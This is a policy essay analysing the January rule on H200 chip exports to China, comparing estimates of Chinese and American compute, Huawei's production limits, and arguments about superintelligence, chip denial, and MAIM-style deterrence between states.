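By most estimates, the January rule would let Chinese companies buy between 850,000 and one million H200s. On paper, that is about as much processing power as Huawei will produce in 2026, but only around 4 percent of what Nvidia will produce. To make these comparisons, analysts had to guess at Huawei's output and Chinese demand, and find a way to add up the processing power of very different chips.

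### Counting in H100s

Analysts usually measure chips' computing power in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. An H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 can do 1,979 trillion, so an H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents. An H200 counts as one because its processor is as fast as the H100's.

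Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses total processing performance instead. This gives the same result for the H20 and H200 but not for Blackwell chips. The B300, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, is worth about 2.3 H100s on 8-bit numbers. It can also work on 4-bit numbers three times as fast, and because total processing performance uses a chip's best result, this raises the B300's value to about 3.4 H100s. The higher figure is fair only if developers can use 4-bit arithmetic. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* found no evidence that any company had yet used 4-bit arithmetic at scale in a way that took advantage of the extra speed.

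More seriously, H100-equivalents ignore memory, so a chip can rank very differently for training and inference. The table converts 100,000 of each chip into H100s in two ways. The Ascend 950DT is the better of Huawei's two new chips for 2026.

| 100,000 of this chip | H100-equivalents by processing performance | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 15,000 | 119,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 51,000 | 119,000 |
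| H200 | 100,000 | 143,000 |
| B300 | 341,000 | 239,000 |

Most estimates of how much computing power the H200 sales would give China count only processing power. They came out before November 2026, when Epoch AI published an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while 8-bit processing power grew 2.6-fold.

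### The same training run on H200s and H20s

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model using 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a little less than the estimate for Grok 4. It has 100,000 chips and gets 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. The time needed is the number of operations divided by the speed of the whole cluster:

H200: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) = 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

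H20: 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 148 × 10¹² × 0.4) = 84.5 million seconds, or about 978 days

Few companies would spend more than two and a half years on one training run, since the model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. To match the H200s, the company would need about 670,000 H20s.

The performance gap between the H200 and the H20 nearly disappears for inference limited by memory bandwidth. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes per second from memory and an H20 about 4.0, so work that takes a group of H200s 100 days would take the same number of H20s about 120 days.

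Both calculations are idealised. The training example uses the same 40 percent figure for both chips, but 670,000 H20s would have to exchange far more data than 100,000 H200s, and more of them would break down during the run. The inference example ignores the H200's larger memory, which may raise its real advantage well above 20 percent. If the company trained in 8-bit numbers, both runs could take about half as long, but each H20 would still be nearly seven times slower than an H200.

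A company needs chips for research as well as for its final training run. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training or running its public models. A Chinese company with just enough H200s for one big run would have none left for the experiments that make such a run worthwhile.

### How many H200s China could buy

The rule limits exports of each chip to half of what American customers have received. CNAS (2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in total and assumed that 85 percent had gone to American customers, which would limit H200 exports to 850,000. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. CNAS calculated that the total would be 2.3 million if officials licensed every chip the rule newly allows, but it thought they would license only the chips on which the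 government collects the 25 percent charge.

Other think tanks got similar results. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) put the limit at up to a million chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cited an estimate of just under a million, more than twice its forecast for Chinese production of comparable chips that year. The exact limit depends on Nvidia's sales records. If Nvidia had sold 2.3 million H200s instead of two million, CNAS's method would give about 980,000.

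Analysts disagree more about how large an increase this would be. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from another think tank, IAPS, says that exports at a limit of 890,000 H200s would raise China's total processing power over 250 percent above its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of less than about 360,000 H200s. But Epoch estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and 890,000 H200s would be an increase of about 100 percent over that.

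The increase is smaller still relative to all the chips China already has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. That implies a total of about two million, so 850,000 H200s would add a little over 40 percent. These percentages can all be correct because they use different baselines, so a claim that the sales would "double" or "triple" China's compute means little unless it states which baseline it uses.

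### What unlimited sales would have meant

The most alarming estimates date from December 2025, before the government had announced a volume limit. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, or about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produced. CFR thought that share plausible because China had provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The sales would give China more compute in 2026 than it could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

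CFR imagined four Chinese companies splitting three million H200s equally, with each putting its 750,000 in one data centre. Each site would have had nearly three times the computing power of xAI's Colossus, which CFR considered the largest data centre then operating. Under a total limit of 850,000, each company would get about 210,000, fewer than the 275,000 H200-equivalents CFR counted at Colossus. The largest data centres have also grown since, and by Epoch's figures, 210,000 H200s would have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's computing power by late 2026.

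The Institute for Progress also looked at sales without a limit, and asked how much they would reduce the American lead. It estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the US would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. The higher figure assumes that American companies make full use of 4-bit arithmetic. With unlimited H200 sales, the US would get only 1.3 to 4 times as much in 8-bit terms, or 2.1 to 6.7 times as much if 4-bit arithmetic became useful. (The report's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.)

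These ranges cover nine scenarios, which differ in how much China buys and whether making H200s would take factory capacity away from Blackwells. The Institute for Progress assumed that Chinese buyers would spend as much on H200s as they would have on B30As, that Beijing would add up to $15 billion in subsidies, and that some Blackwells would be smuggled.

The Institute had to work out how much compute this money would buy. To match the 8-bit speed of one B300 server, a company needs 2.25 H200 servers. Going by rental prices, the H200 servers cost 1.23 times as much. They need 2.25 times as much networking equipment and about 1.5 times as much electricity. In a typical B300 cluster, servers account for 71 percent of the cost, networking for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent, so the relative cost of the H200 cluster is:

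0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.5 = 1.45

The Institute rounds the extra cost to 50 percent. That is substantial, but a government could afford it, which weakens the argument that China can't catch up using an older generation of chips. If 4-bit training becomes common, though, the H200 cluster will offer only about a fifth as much computing power per dollar as the B300 cluster.

Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. If 850,000 of Nvidia's go to China under the limit, the ratio falls to about 13. This rough estimate leaves out other chipmakers on both sides and the chips Nvidia sells to third countries. Including Google's chips would increase the American lead considerably, since Broadcom, which helps design them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone. The volume limit is probably the most important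 condition in the January rule, because with it the sales would roughly halve a very large lead rather than nearly eliminate it.

The US lead in installed chips is smaller than its 26-to-one lead in yearly output. Using customs records, Epoch estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made, a ratio of about seven to one. This ratio is lower partly because China bought many American chips legally in earlier years and because Nvidia sells much of its output in other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11 percent by electrical power, though this measure favours whichever country has the less efficient chips.

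China's share could be higher than any of these figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) warned that data on Chinese AI systems cover only those researchers have verified and should be read as lower bounds.

### What Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 vary widely. The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips is at the low end, while CFR reported 300,000 to 400,000, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans. To avoid underestimating Huawei, CFR also modeled output of 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, assumptions it called "very aggressive".

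They may have been about right for 2025. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that Huawei had made 800,000 chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026. But CFR's conclusion hardly depended on the number. In its aggressive case, Huawei would produce 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is just under 4 percent, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of its range. Huawei may therefore be making several times more chips than American officials estimated in 2025 and still be falling behind, because Nvidia is also increasing its production and is improving its chips faster.

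The main obstacle for Huawei is high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips on top of one another and placing the stack beside the processor. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the US restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It breaks down Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year by their memory:

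- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use a slower type of memory, which gives them less than half the H100's memory bandwidth.
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 more 950DTs use smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

Only about one in six would have high-bandwidth memory made in China.

China seems to have more room to expand its production of processors. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make millions of Ascend processors a month from 20,000 silicon wafers, less than half its advanced monthly capacity at the end of 2025. CFR was more sceptical. It noted that Huawei's new chips for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C, and suggested that SMIC was struggling to make good processors in large numbers. Epoch's explanation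 is that Huawei chose smaller processors because a defect is less likely to ruin them. That would make the chips weaker but easier to produce, which fits SemiAnalysis's view that the supply of processors doesn't limit the number of finished chips.

Epoch also estimated how much computing power Huawei could produce using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it can produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times as Chinese factories expand, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, which Epoch considers implausible, it would still produce only about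 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

The gap is smaller for inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese memory would be 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028.

China can build a large cluster even though it is far behind in total output. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, but at 40 percent of peak speed it could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 180 days.

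It would probably take longer in practice. DeepSeek researchers found the 910C only 60 percent as good as an H100, according to CFR, although it has about 80 percent of the processing power on paper. Epoch reports that DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips and couldn't complete the run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. H200s would make such runs much more reliable, and 850,000 of them would be enough for eight runs at a time.

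### Whether imports replace Chinese chips or add to them

If every H200 sold in China meant one fewer Huawei Ascend chip, the sales would add much less to China's compute and might also hold Huawei back. Huang had warned that banning the H20 would strengthen Chinese chipmakers. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, agreed and added that American companies needed foreign revenue to pay for research.

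Chinese chips gained market share after the H20 ban. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, because official Nvidia exports had paused. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

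A larger market share doesn't prove that Huawei produced more because of the ban. Suppose Chinese factories make and sell 900,000 chips and importers bring in 100,000, giving domestic chips a 90 percent share. If imports then rise to 900,000 and domestic production and sales stay the same, that share drops to 50 percent.

The Institute for Progress argues that imported H200s would mostly add to China's own chip production, not replace it, as long as Huawei can't meet demand. Beijing can also require state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to buy Chinese chips. The Institute cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend processors in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first, and sees no reason for China to scale back that increase because of H200 imports.

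Chinese companies' limited budgets could complicate this argument. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. CFR thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get chips, in which case they would spend more if they could buy H200s. But Epoch reports that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A company with a tight budget might well buy H200s instead of Huawei's Ascends. Huawei could probably sell those Ascends to someone else while chips are this scarce, though perhaps for less.

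As with the H20, imports are more likely to slow the development of Huawei's software. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. The Institute for Progress accepts that Chinese developers could help Huawei improve its software, but thinks this would help little without many more chips to run it on.

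The sales would mostly add to China's compute in 2026 and 2027, but the case gets weaker after that. SemiAnalysis expects the Chinese memory maker CXMT to increase its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Once Huawei can get enough memory, it may run short of customers, and American sales could then take business from it.

H200 sales could also leave fewer chips for American companies. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) gives an example from March 2026, when sales to China stalled and Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity from H200s to Rubin chips, for which it had firm American orders. A wafer used for Blackwells yields more computing power than one used for H200s, so American companies could lose more computing power than China gains. Selling H200s that Nvidia has already made doesn't use any of this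 capacity.

### Compute and a bid for superintelligence

These estimates show that 850,000 H200s would roughly double the compute China gets from Huawei in a year. But nobody knows how much compute it would take to build superintelligence, so the estimates can't show whether the chips would make a rival bid possible or whether China could make one without them.

A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much a single project could use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* found that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies would likewise spread their H200s over many products and customers unless the government made them pool the chips. A Chinese project with most of the country's compute could be larger than an American company's biggest project, even if the US had several times as much compute overall.

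Better training methods make it even harder to set a safe limit. Egan reports that the compute needed for a given level of ability has halved every eight months. If that continues, a model that needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations today will need only an eighth as many in two years, and the 100,000 H20s that would have taken 978 days to train it could do so in about 122. American companies would benefit from the same methods and would probably have moved on to much larger models, so China might be no closer to the lead. But if superintelligence requires a fixed level of ability rather than a lead over others, chips that were too weak when the US sold them could eventually be enough.

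## The dispute over whether superintelligence justifies denying chips to China

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so the argument over chip sales depends largely on what people expect from AI. In January 2026, Foreign Affairs published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that tried to make those expectations explicit. Jake Sullivan, who had set out the aim of the 2022 controls, wrote it with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government.

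Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether rivals will find breakthroughs easy to copy, and whether China is racing to build the best models or plans to imitate them cheaply. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds:

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What they advise on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
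| One | Reachable | Hard | Racing | Tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" |
| Two | Reachable | Hard | Not racing | Protect the compute, model weights and talent behind the US lead |
| Three | Reachable | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time |
| Four | Reachable | Easy | Not racing | Nothing specific |
| Five | Out of reach | Hard | Racing | Keep controls to slow China, without hindering American AI abroad |
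| Six | Out of reach | Hard | Not racing | Share AI with partners but keep critical parts at home |
| Seven | Out of reach | Easy | Racing | Controls help less, and might hinder the spread of American AI |
| Eight | Out of reach | Easy | Not racing | Nothing specific |

Their advice depends more on how hard it is to catch up than on whether superintelligence is possible. They would keep chip controls in World Five, where AI levels off, but think they might be useless in World Three, where superintelligence is possible. They acknowledge that export controls affect how hard it is to catch up, so a government can't simply find out which world it is in and then choose a chip policy to match.

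Sullivan and Feldman recommend planning for the most likely world, guarding against the most dangerous ones, and asking which policies the government could reverse if it proved wrong. Withholding chips is easier to reverse than selling them, because the US can lift a ban in a day but can't take back 850,000 H200s. Lifting a ban might not undo all its effects, though, since Chinese customers who had switched to Huawei might stay with it.

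Sullivan's own opposition to the sales doesn't depend on superintelligence. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) says the competition with China has no finish line, yet still calls looser chip controls "voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages" the US and its allies have.

### The claim that AI progress has slowed

In its February 2026 reply, Brookings accepted that a chip blockade might make sense if superintelligence were very close and required chips that only the US had. But it argued that AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall" and that the leading models had become commodities, differing mainly in price and ease of use. It concluded that strict controls would shut American companies out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market for little benefit, so the government was probably right to loosen them.

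The claim that AI progress has hit a wall looks weaker than it once did. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic gave selected partners access to its model Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic has a reason to promote its own model, but bug fixes are harder to dismiss than a few extra points on a benchmark. Progress stayed fast for the rest of the year, so by December 2026 a plateau was a weak argument for chip sales.

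None of this proves that superintelligence is near. AI could keep getting much better at finding software flaws, where a computer can check the answer, and improve more slowly at work that is harder to judge. Brookings could still make the weaker claim that superintelligence is many years away. But Sullivan and Feldman recommend that the US keep its controls even then, in World Five, and Brookings would have to explain why it shouldn't.

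Brookings also assumes that superintelligence, if achievable, would be hard to copy, although Sullivan and Feldman treated these as separate questions. Brookings's best evidence concerns copying. The Chinese company Zhipu used only Chinese chips to build GLM-5, a model with coding abilities similar to those of American models. If many Chinese companies could do the same, that would be a good argument for loosening the controls even if AI progress were rapid. But Huawei's limited chip output makes it doubtful that many could do so at once.

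### The case for denial

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made one of the fullest arguments for compute denial. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, imagines AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that had such AI when others had nothing comparable could overpower other countries. It could also repress its own people without relying on human enforcers, who sometimes refuse orders.
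2. Each generation of AI will help to build the next, so the leader may pull further ahead.
3. China is the autocracy most likely to take the lead, and chips and chipmaking tools are the greatest bottleneck.
4. China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and the critical period for AI will very likely fall within those years.

He concludes that the US should sell China no chips, chipmaking tools or data centres.

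The argument for denying chips to China depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's paper now looks to 2028. A short delay weakens the argument only slightly. Epoch expects that in 2028 Nvidia will still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei could with Chinese memory, so China would still be short of chips if Amodei were wrong by another year or two, though it might not be if he were wrong by a decade.

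Ding's better objection is that armies and economies take a long time to absorb a new technology. Anthropic expects a government to field a new military capability within weeks. Ding studied more than ten earlier technologies, including electricity, and found that the process took decades. AI might be faster because, unlike electricity, it can do some of the work of adopting itself. Ding allows for this, but notes that when three OpenAI engineers had AI write all the code for a product, they spent every Friday for a while cleaning up the results.

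Amodei compares chip sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and then bragging that Boeing made the missile casings. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reported that he repeated the North Korea comparison at Davos that month and called the H200 decision "crazy". The comparison describes the danger poorly, because a nuclear weapon is dangerous on delivery, whereas an H200 does little without thousands of others, along with engineers, data and electricity. Many of the chips would also run shopping assistants and chatbots. The joke about Boeing works better, because a supplier's revenue is no comfort if its product makes a rival much stronger. Nvidia's sales figures therefore can't show that the US is winning.

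Amodei also thinks denial would make AI safer, because a lead of a few years would give democracies time to build it more carefully. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the US and China were evenly matched, there would be "basically nothing" to stop either from pushing ahead. But chip controls don't make American companies use the extra time for safety, and those companies are also racing each other. Amodei wants common legal rules to address this, and admits that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest ones.

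It is possible to estimate roughly how much of that time the H200 sales would cost. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post that supports chip controls, equates ten times as much compute with a lead of one to two years. The sales allowed under the January rule would roughly halve Nvidia's lead over Huawei in yearly output. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, the loss is the logarithm of 2 (about 0.30) multiplied by one or two years:

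0.30 × 12 months = 3.6 months

0.30 × 24 months = 7.2 months

That is a large loss if the lead is only a year, though this estimate treats yearly chip output as a measure of what the best AI projects can use.

Anthropic's 2028 paper describes two futures. In the first, the US tightens its controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. China doesn't match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies have time to set rules for AI. In the second, the US leaves loopholes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains the advantage by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

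Refusing to sell H200s wouldn't be enough to bring about the first future. Anthropic also wants to stop smuggling, Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on answers from a rival's better model. If distillation works as well as Anthropic says, it would help China keep up even with fewer chips. Ding also objects that there are more than two possible futures, since China could have excellent models and still be slow to use them. He notes that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

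Buchanan and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Is Doubling Down on His Disastrous A.I. Chip Policy*, reach the same conclusion as Amodei without mentioning superintelligence. Ben Buchanan advised the Biden White House on AI, and Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They argue that the US shouldn't sell China chips at any price, because AI will improve China's weapons, cyber operations and intelligence analysis, and China can't make enough good chips on its own. They rely on the Commerce Department's estimate that China can make 200,000 chips a year, which was probably much too low. China is short of chips even if it can make more than that, but a smaller shortage makes the H200s less valuable to it.

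Their argument is stronger for some military uses than for others. A drone that recognises vehicles may need only a small model, which China could train and run on its own chips. Finding flaws in well-defended American networks probably takes a model near the frontier, and H200s would help much more with that. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook*, a paper from the conservative think tank American Compass, argues that officials can't separate civilian sales from military ones at all, since software that plans commercial deliveries can also plan military supplies.

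Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and chips that Nvidia doesn't sell to China may go to American developers like Anthropic. The Washington Times' *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China*, a commentary supporting chip exports to China, accuses some American AI companies of "furiously lobbying" against the sales because they fear Chinese competition. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its forecasts against other sources, but it does little to answer the military argument, which people with no AI company to protect have also made.

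### The case for selling

Officials who defended the sales rarely discussed superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying "Winning the AI race = market share". David Sacks warned that China was exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to developing countries, and that the US would lose the race in much of the world if it didn't make its own technology as easy to buy. Jensen Huang argued that China would replace American chips with its own if the US withheld them.

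Together, these claims extend Lutnick's dependence argument to the whole world: the country whose technology the world uses will lead in AI, so the US should sell before Huawei does.

AI Frontiers argues that this wrongly treats AI like 5G mobile networks, where a country that buys Huawei's equipment also has to use Huawei's software. An Nvidia chip can run anyone's model. Of 103 models that Chinese developers produced in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, and those models still competed with American ones.

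Sacks's warning is also mostly about other countries. The US can sell chips to Brazil or Indonesia without selling any to China. AI Frontiers reported in December 2025 that Huawei wasn't yet exporting AI chips and was unlikely to do so until it could meet demand at home. H200s would help meet that demand. In Anthropic's second future, China can export its own chips because American ones are serving its domestic market. If Sacks is right to worry about Huawei abroad, that is a reason to withhold American chips from China so that Huawei keeps selling its own chips there.

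Measuring the race by market share makes most sense in Sullivan and Feldman's last two worlds, where AI levels off and everyone can copy it. If superintelligence is a few years away and hard to copy, a larger share of the Chinese chip market in 2026 matters very little by comparison. Krishnan and Sacks may well not expect superintelligence soon, but their argument depends on the assumption that it isn't coming soon, and they don't defend that assumption in these remarks.

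Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in selling chips to China, a market it estimates at $50 billion. RealClearMarkets' *Chip Exports Must Take Center Stage at the Next Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) repeats that estimate and counts the exports as a benefit to the United States. The exports do benefit the country, though opponents sometimes write as if the money didn't matter. AI Frontiers favours earning that money by renting foreign customers time on chips in American data centres instead, where the operator could notice a very large training run and stop it.

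### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American chips would push it to develop its own more effectively. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025), Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argues that advanced chips mainly make AI cheaper, and that China can cut costs in other ways, such as better software, cheap electricity and linking many weaker chips. He thinks the controls barely slowed China but made chips a matter of national pride and set off a wave of investment.

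Chinese buyers seem to have been less satisfied with the alternatives. American Compass cites a report that they ordered 700,000 H20s after the US lifted its ban and before Beijing intervened. Kumar is probably right that China would pay almost any price for AI it considered vital to its armed forces, but a higher price still limits how much AI the rest of the country can use.

Sullivan agrees with Feith that China wanted self-reliance anyway. In The Free Press (2025), Pottinger and a co-author traced the ambition to the founding of the People's Republic. Selling chips didn't obviously change Beijing's mind either. Buchanan and Pottinger cite reports, from the days after Trump approved H200 sales, that China would put another $70 billion into chip production.

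These replies are right about the Chinese government, but the controls also gave companies such as Alibaba and Tencent their own reason to help Huawei. So the controls probably sped up China's chip industry somewhat, especially its software, even though they didn't create the ambition to build one.

Whether that matters again depends on timing. If the next three years matter most for AI, the US should accept a stronger Huawei later in exchange for a chip shortage in China now. Ding argues that over ten years or more, the benefits of the controls shrink and the disadvantages of a Chinese industry independent of American suppliers grow.

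### Favouring sales out of fear of superintelligence

Someone who expects superintelligence soon and fears it could still want the US to sell chips to China. On this view, the right response is an international pause, and rivalry between the US and China is the main obstacle to one. Chip controls are a hostile act in the area where the two countries most need to trust each other. The controls make sense only to someone confident that an American superintelligence would turn out well, and nobody has good grounds for that confidence.

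A larger American lead would also make a pause harder to negotiate. China is unlikely to sign an agreement that leaves it permanently behind, so a pause would have to set the same ceiling for both countries. The further ahead the US is, the more it would have to give up, or the longer it would have to wait for China to catch up. The Cold War is a partial parallel, since the main nuclear arms treaties came after the Soviet Union had largely closed the gap.

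Another version of the argument is meant for people who think superintelligence is far off. Countries usually keep their harshest trade restrictions for pariah states, and fear of becoming one helps to deter military aggression. If China faces such restrictions without having attacked anyone, it has less to lose by attacking. This seems the weaker argument, because China could still lose most of its trade with the West if it invaded Taiwan, and losing access to one product beforehand takes away little of that deterrent.

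The argument from trust is harder to dismiss, and Ding agrees that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety. Anthropic expects the opposite, that China will negotiate more seriously if the US has a large lead. Both views are guesses about how Chinese leaders would react. But the 2025 sales were a poor way to build trust, because the US charged for the licences and held back its best chips, and its commerce secretary talked about addicting Chinese developers to American technology. A pause would also require inspectors to account for the chips in both countries, and every sale increases the number they would have to count.

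In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, Zvi calls compute America's greatest advantage in AI and objects to selling a large part of it. Zvi adds that if the US must sell H200s, it should at least limit the number. Even someone hoping for a pause might agree, since a limited sale would test whether China responded with any goodwill.

### What chip denial does to deterrence

MAIM, the Strategy's plan for deterring a rival's bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, makes compute denial look riskier. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI. Denial is meant to produce one. If denial succeeded, China might sabotage American data centres or become readier to fight over Taiwan. Selling chips would ease that pressure, but would also give China more of the compute it needs for its own bid.

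Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, offers a way to think about the two effects. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, draws on criticism of MAIM from people at RAND, IAPS and MIRI, and on a reply by Hendrycks and Khoja. He divides the theory into claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
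- China therefore attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 percent).
- The US backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25

So Delaney gives MAIM about a one in four chance of restraining the US. The same reasoning applies with the countries swapped. If the numbers were also the same, there would be a 30 percent chance that the US didn't expect a Chinese superintelligence to ruin it, a 25 percent chance that it did and stopped the project, and a 45 percent chance that it did and failed to stop the project. The probabilities are one researcher's judgement, and China might be harder or easier to deter than the US. But anyone who finds them even roughly plausible should want something besides sabotage to hold back a rival project, and limiting chips is an obvious candidate.

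Denial could also make China more likely to attack. Delaney thinks the danger comes from a large gap in abilities, regardless of who passes a particular milestone first. If China expected to stay close behind, it would have little reason to sabotage anyone. If chip sales lowered the first probability from 70 to 50 percent, the chance of MAIM restraining the US would fall from 25 to 18 percent. Supporters of MAIM should have mixed feelings about that, because there would be less sabotage but also less to discourage the US from racing.

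It isn't clear how much China fears falling behind in AI. Astral Codex Ten argued that Chinese leaders didn't really believe in superintelligence, because they were relaxed about having models a year or two behind. Beijing's refusal of the H20 in 2025 fits this, since a government afraid of falling fatally behind would probably have taken the chips. Delaney expects China to become more aware of the stakes as AI improves, so denying it chips could be fairly safe now but more provocative later.

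Denying chips to China might also make an invasion of Taiwan more likely. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion. That is only the moderator's opinion, but there is a sensible reason for it. If China can't buy chips made in Taiwan, it loses less if a war destroys the factories, while the US loses as much as before. Capturing the factories intact would help China less than it might seem, because they depend on machines and servicing from foreign companies. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than AI chips, so a few hundred thousand H200s probably wouldn't change its decision about invading much.

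At the volumes in the January rule, the sales would probably do more to help China build superintelligence than to reassure it. The computing power Nvidia produced for buyers outside China would still be about 13 times Huawei's output, which China could easily regard as a large disadvantage. Yet 850,000 H200s would be enough for eight simultaneous training runs of roughly Grok 4's size. Unlimited sales would narrow the gap much more, but each government might then fear that the other was weeks from a breakthrough, and have less time to check before deciding whether to attack.

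The choice also depends on whether a state can detect and disable a rival's project. China could be provoked into effective sabotage only if it could follow American progress and reach the data centres. Delaney thinks Chinese spies could probably follow that progress, though a sudden improvement in methods might surprise them. To rely on MAIM while selling chips, the US would need similar access in China. BIS can learn from a licence which data centre is supposed to hold the H200s, which helps a little, but not what program they are running.

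A government also has to decide when a project has gone too far. Critics of MAIM point out that a country can add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. Defenders reply that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its jets, so it is more careful. Chip sales make the problem harder, because a country with more chips can spread its training over more sites or keep some chips in reserve. This added difficulty probably outweighs the benefit of what the US would learn from the licences.

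The more someone trusts sabotage to stop a Chinese bid for superintelligence, the less they need to deny China chips. Someone who thinks neither country could sabotage the other's project has a stronger case for denial and less reason to fear a violent response to it. The worst case is that China can sabotage American data centres but the US can't sabotage Chinese ones, because denial would then be both more necessary and more dangerous.

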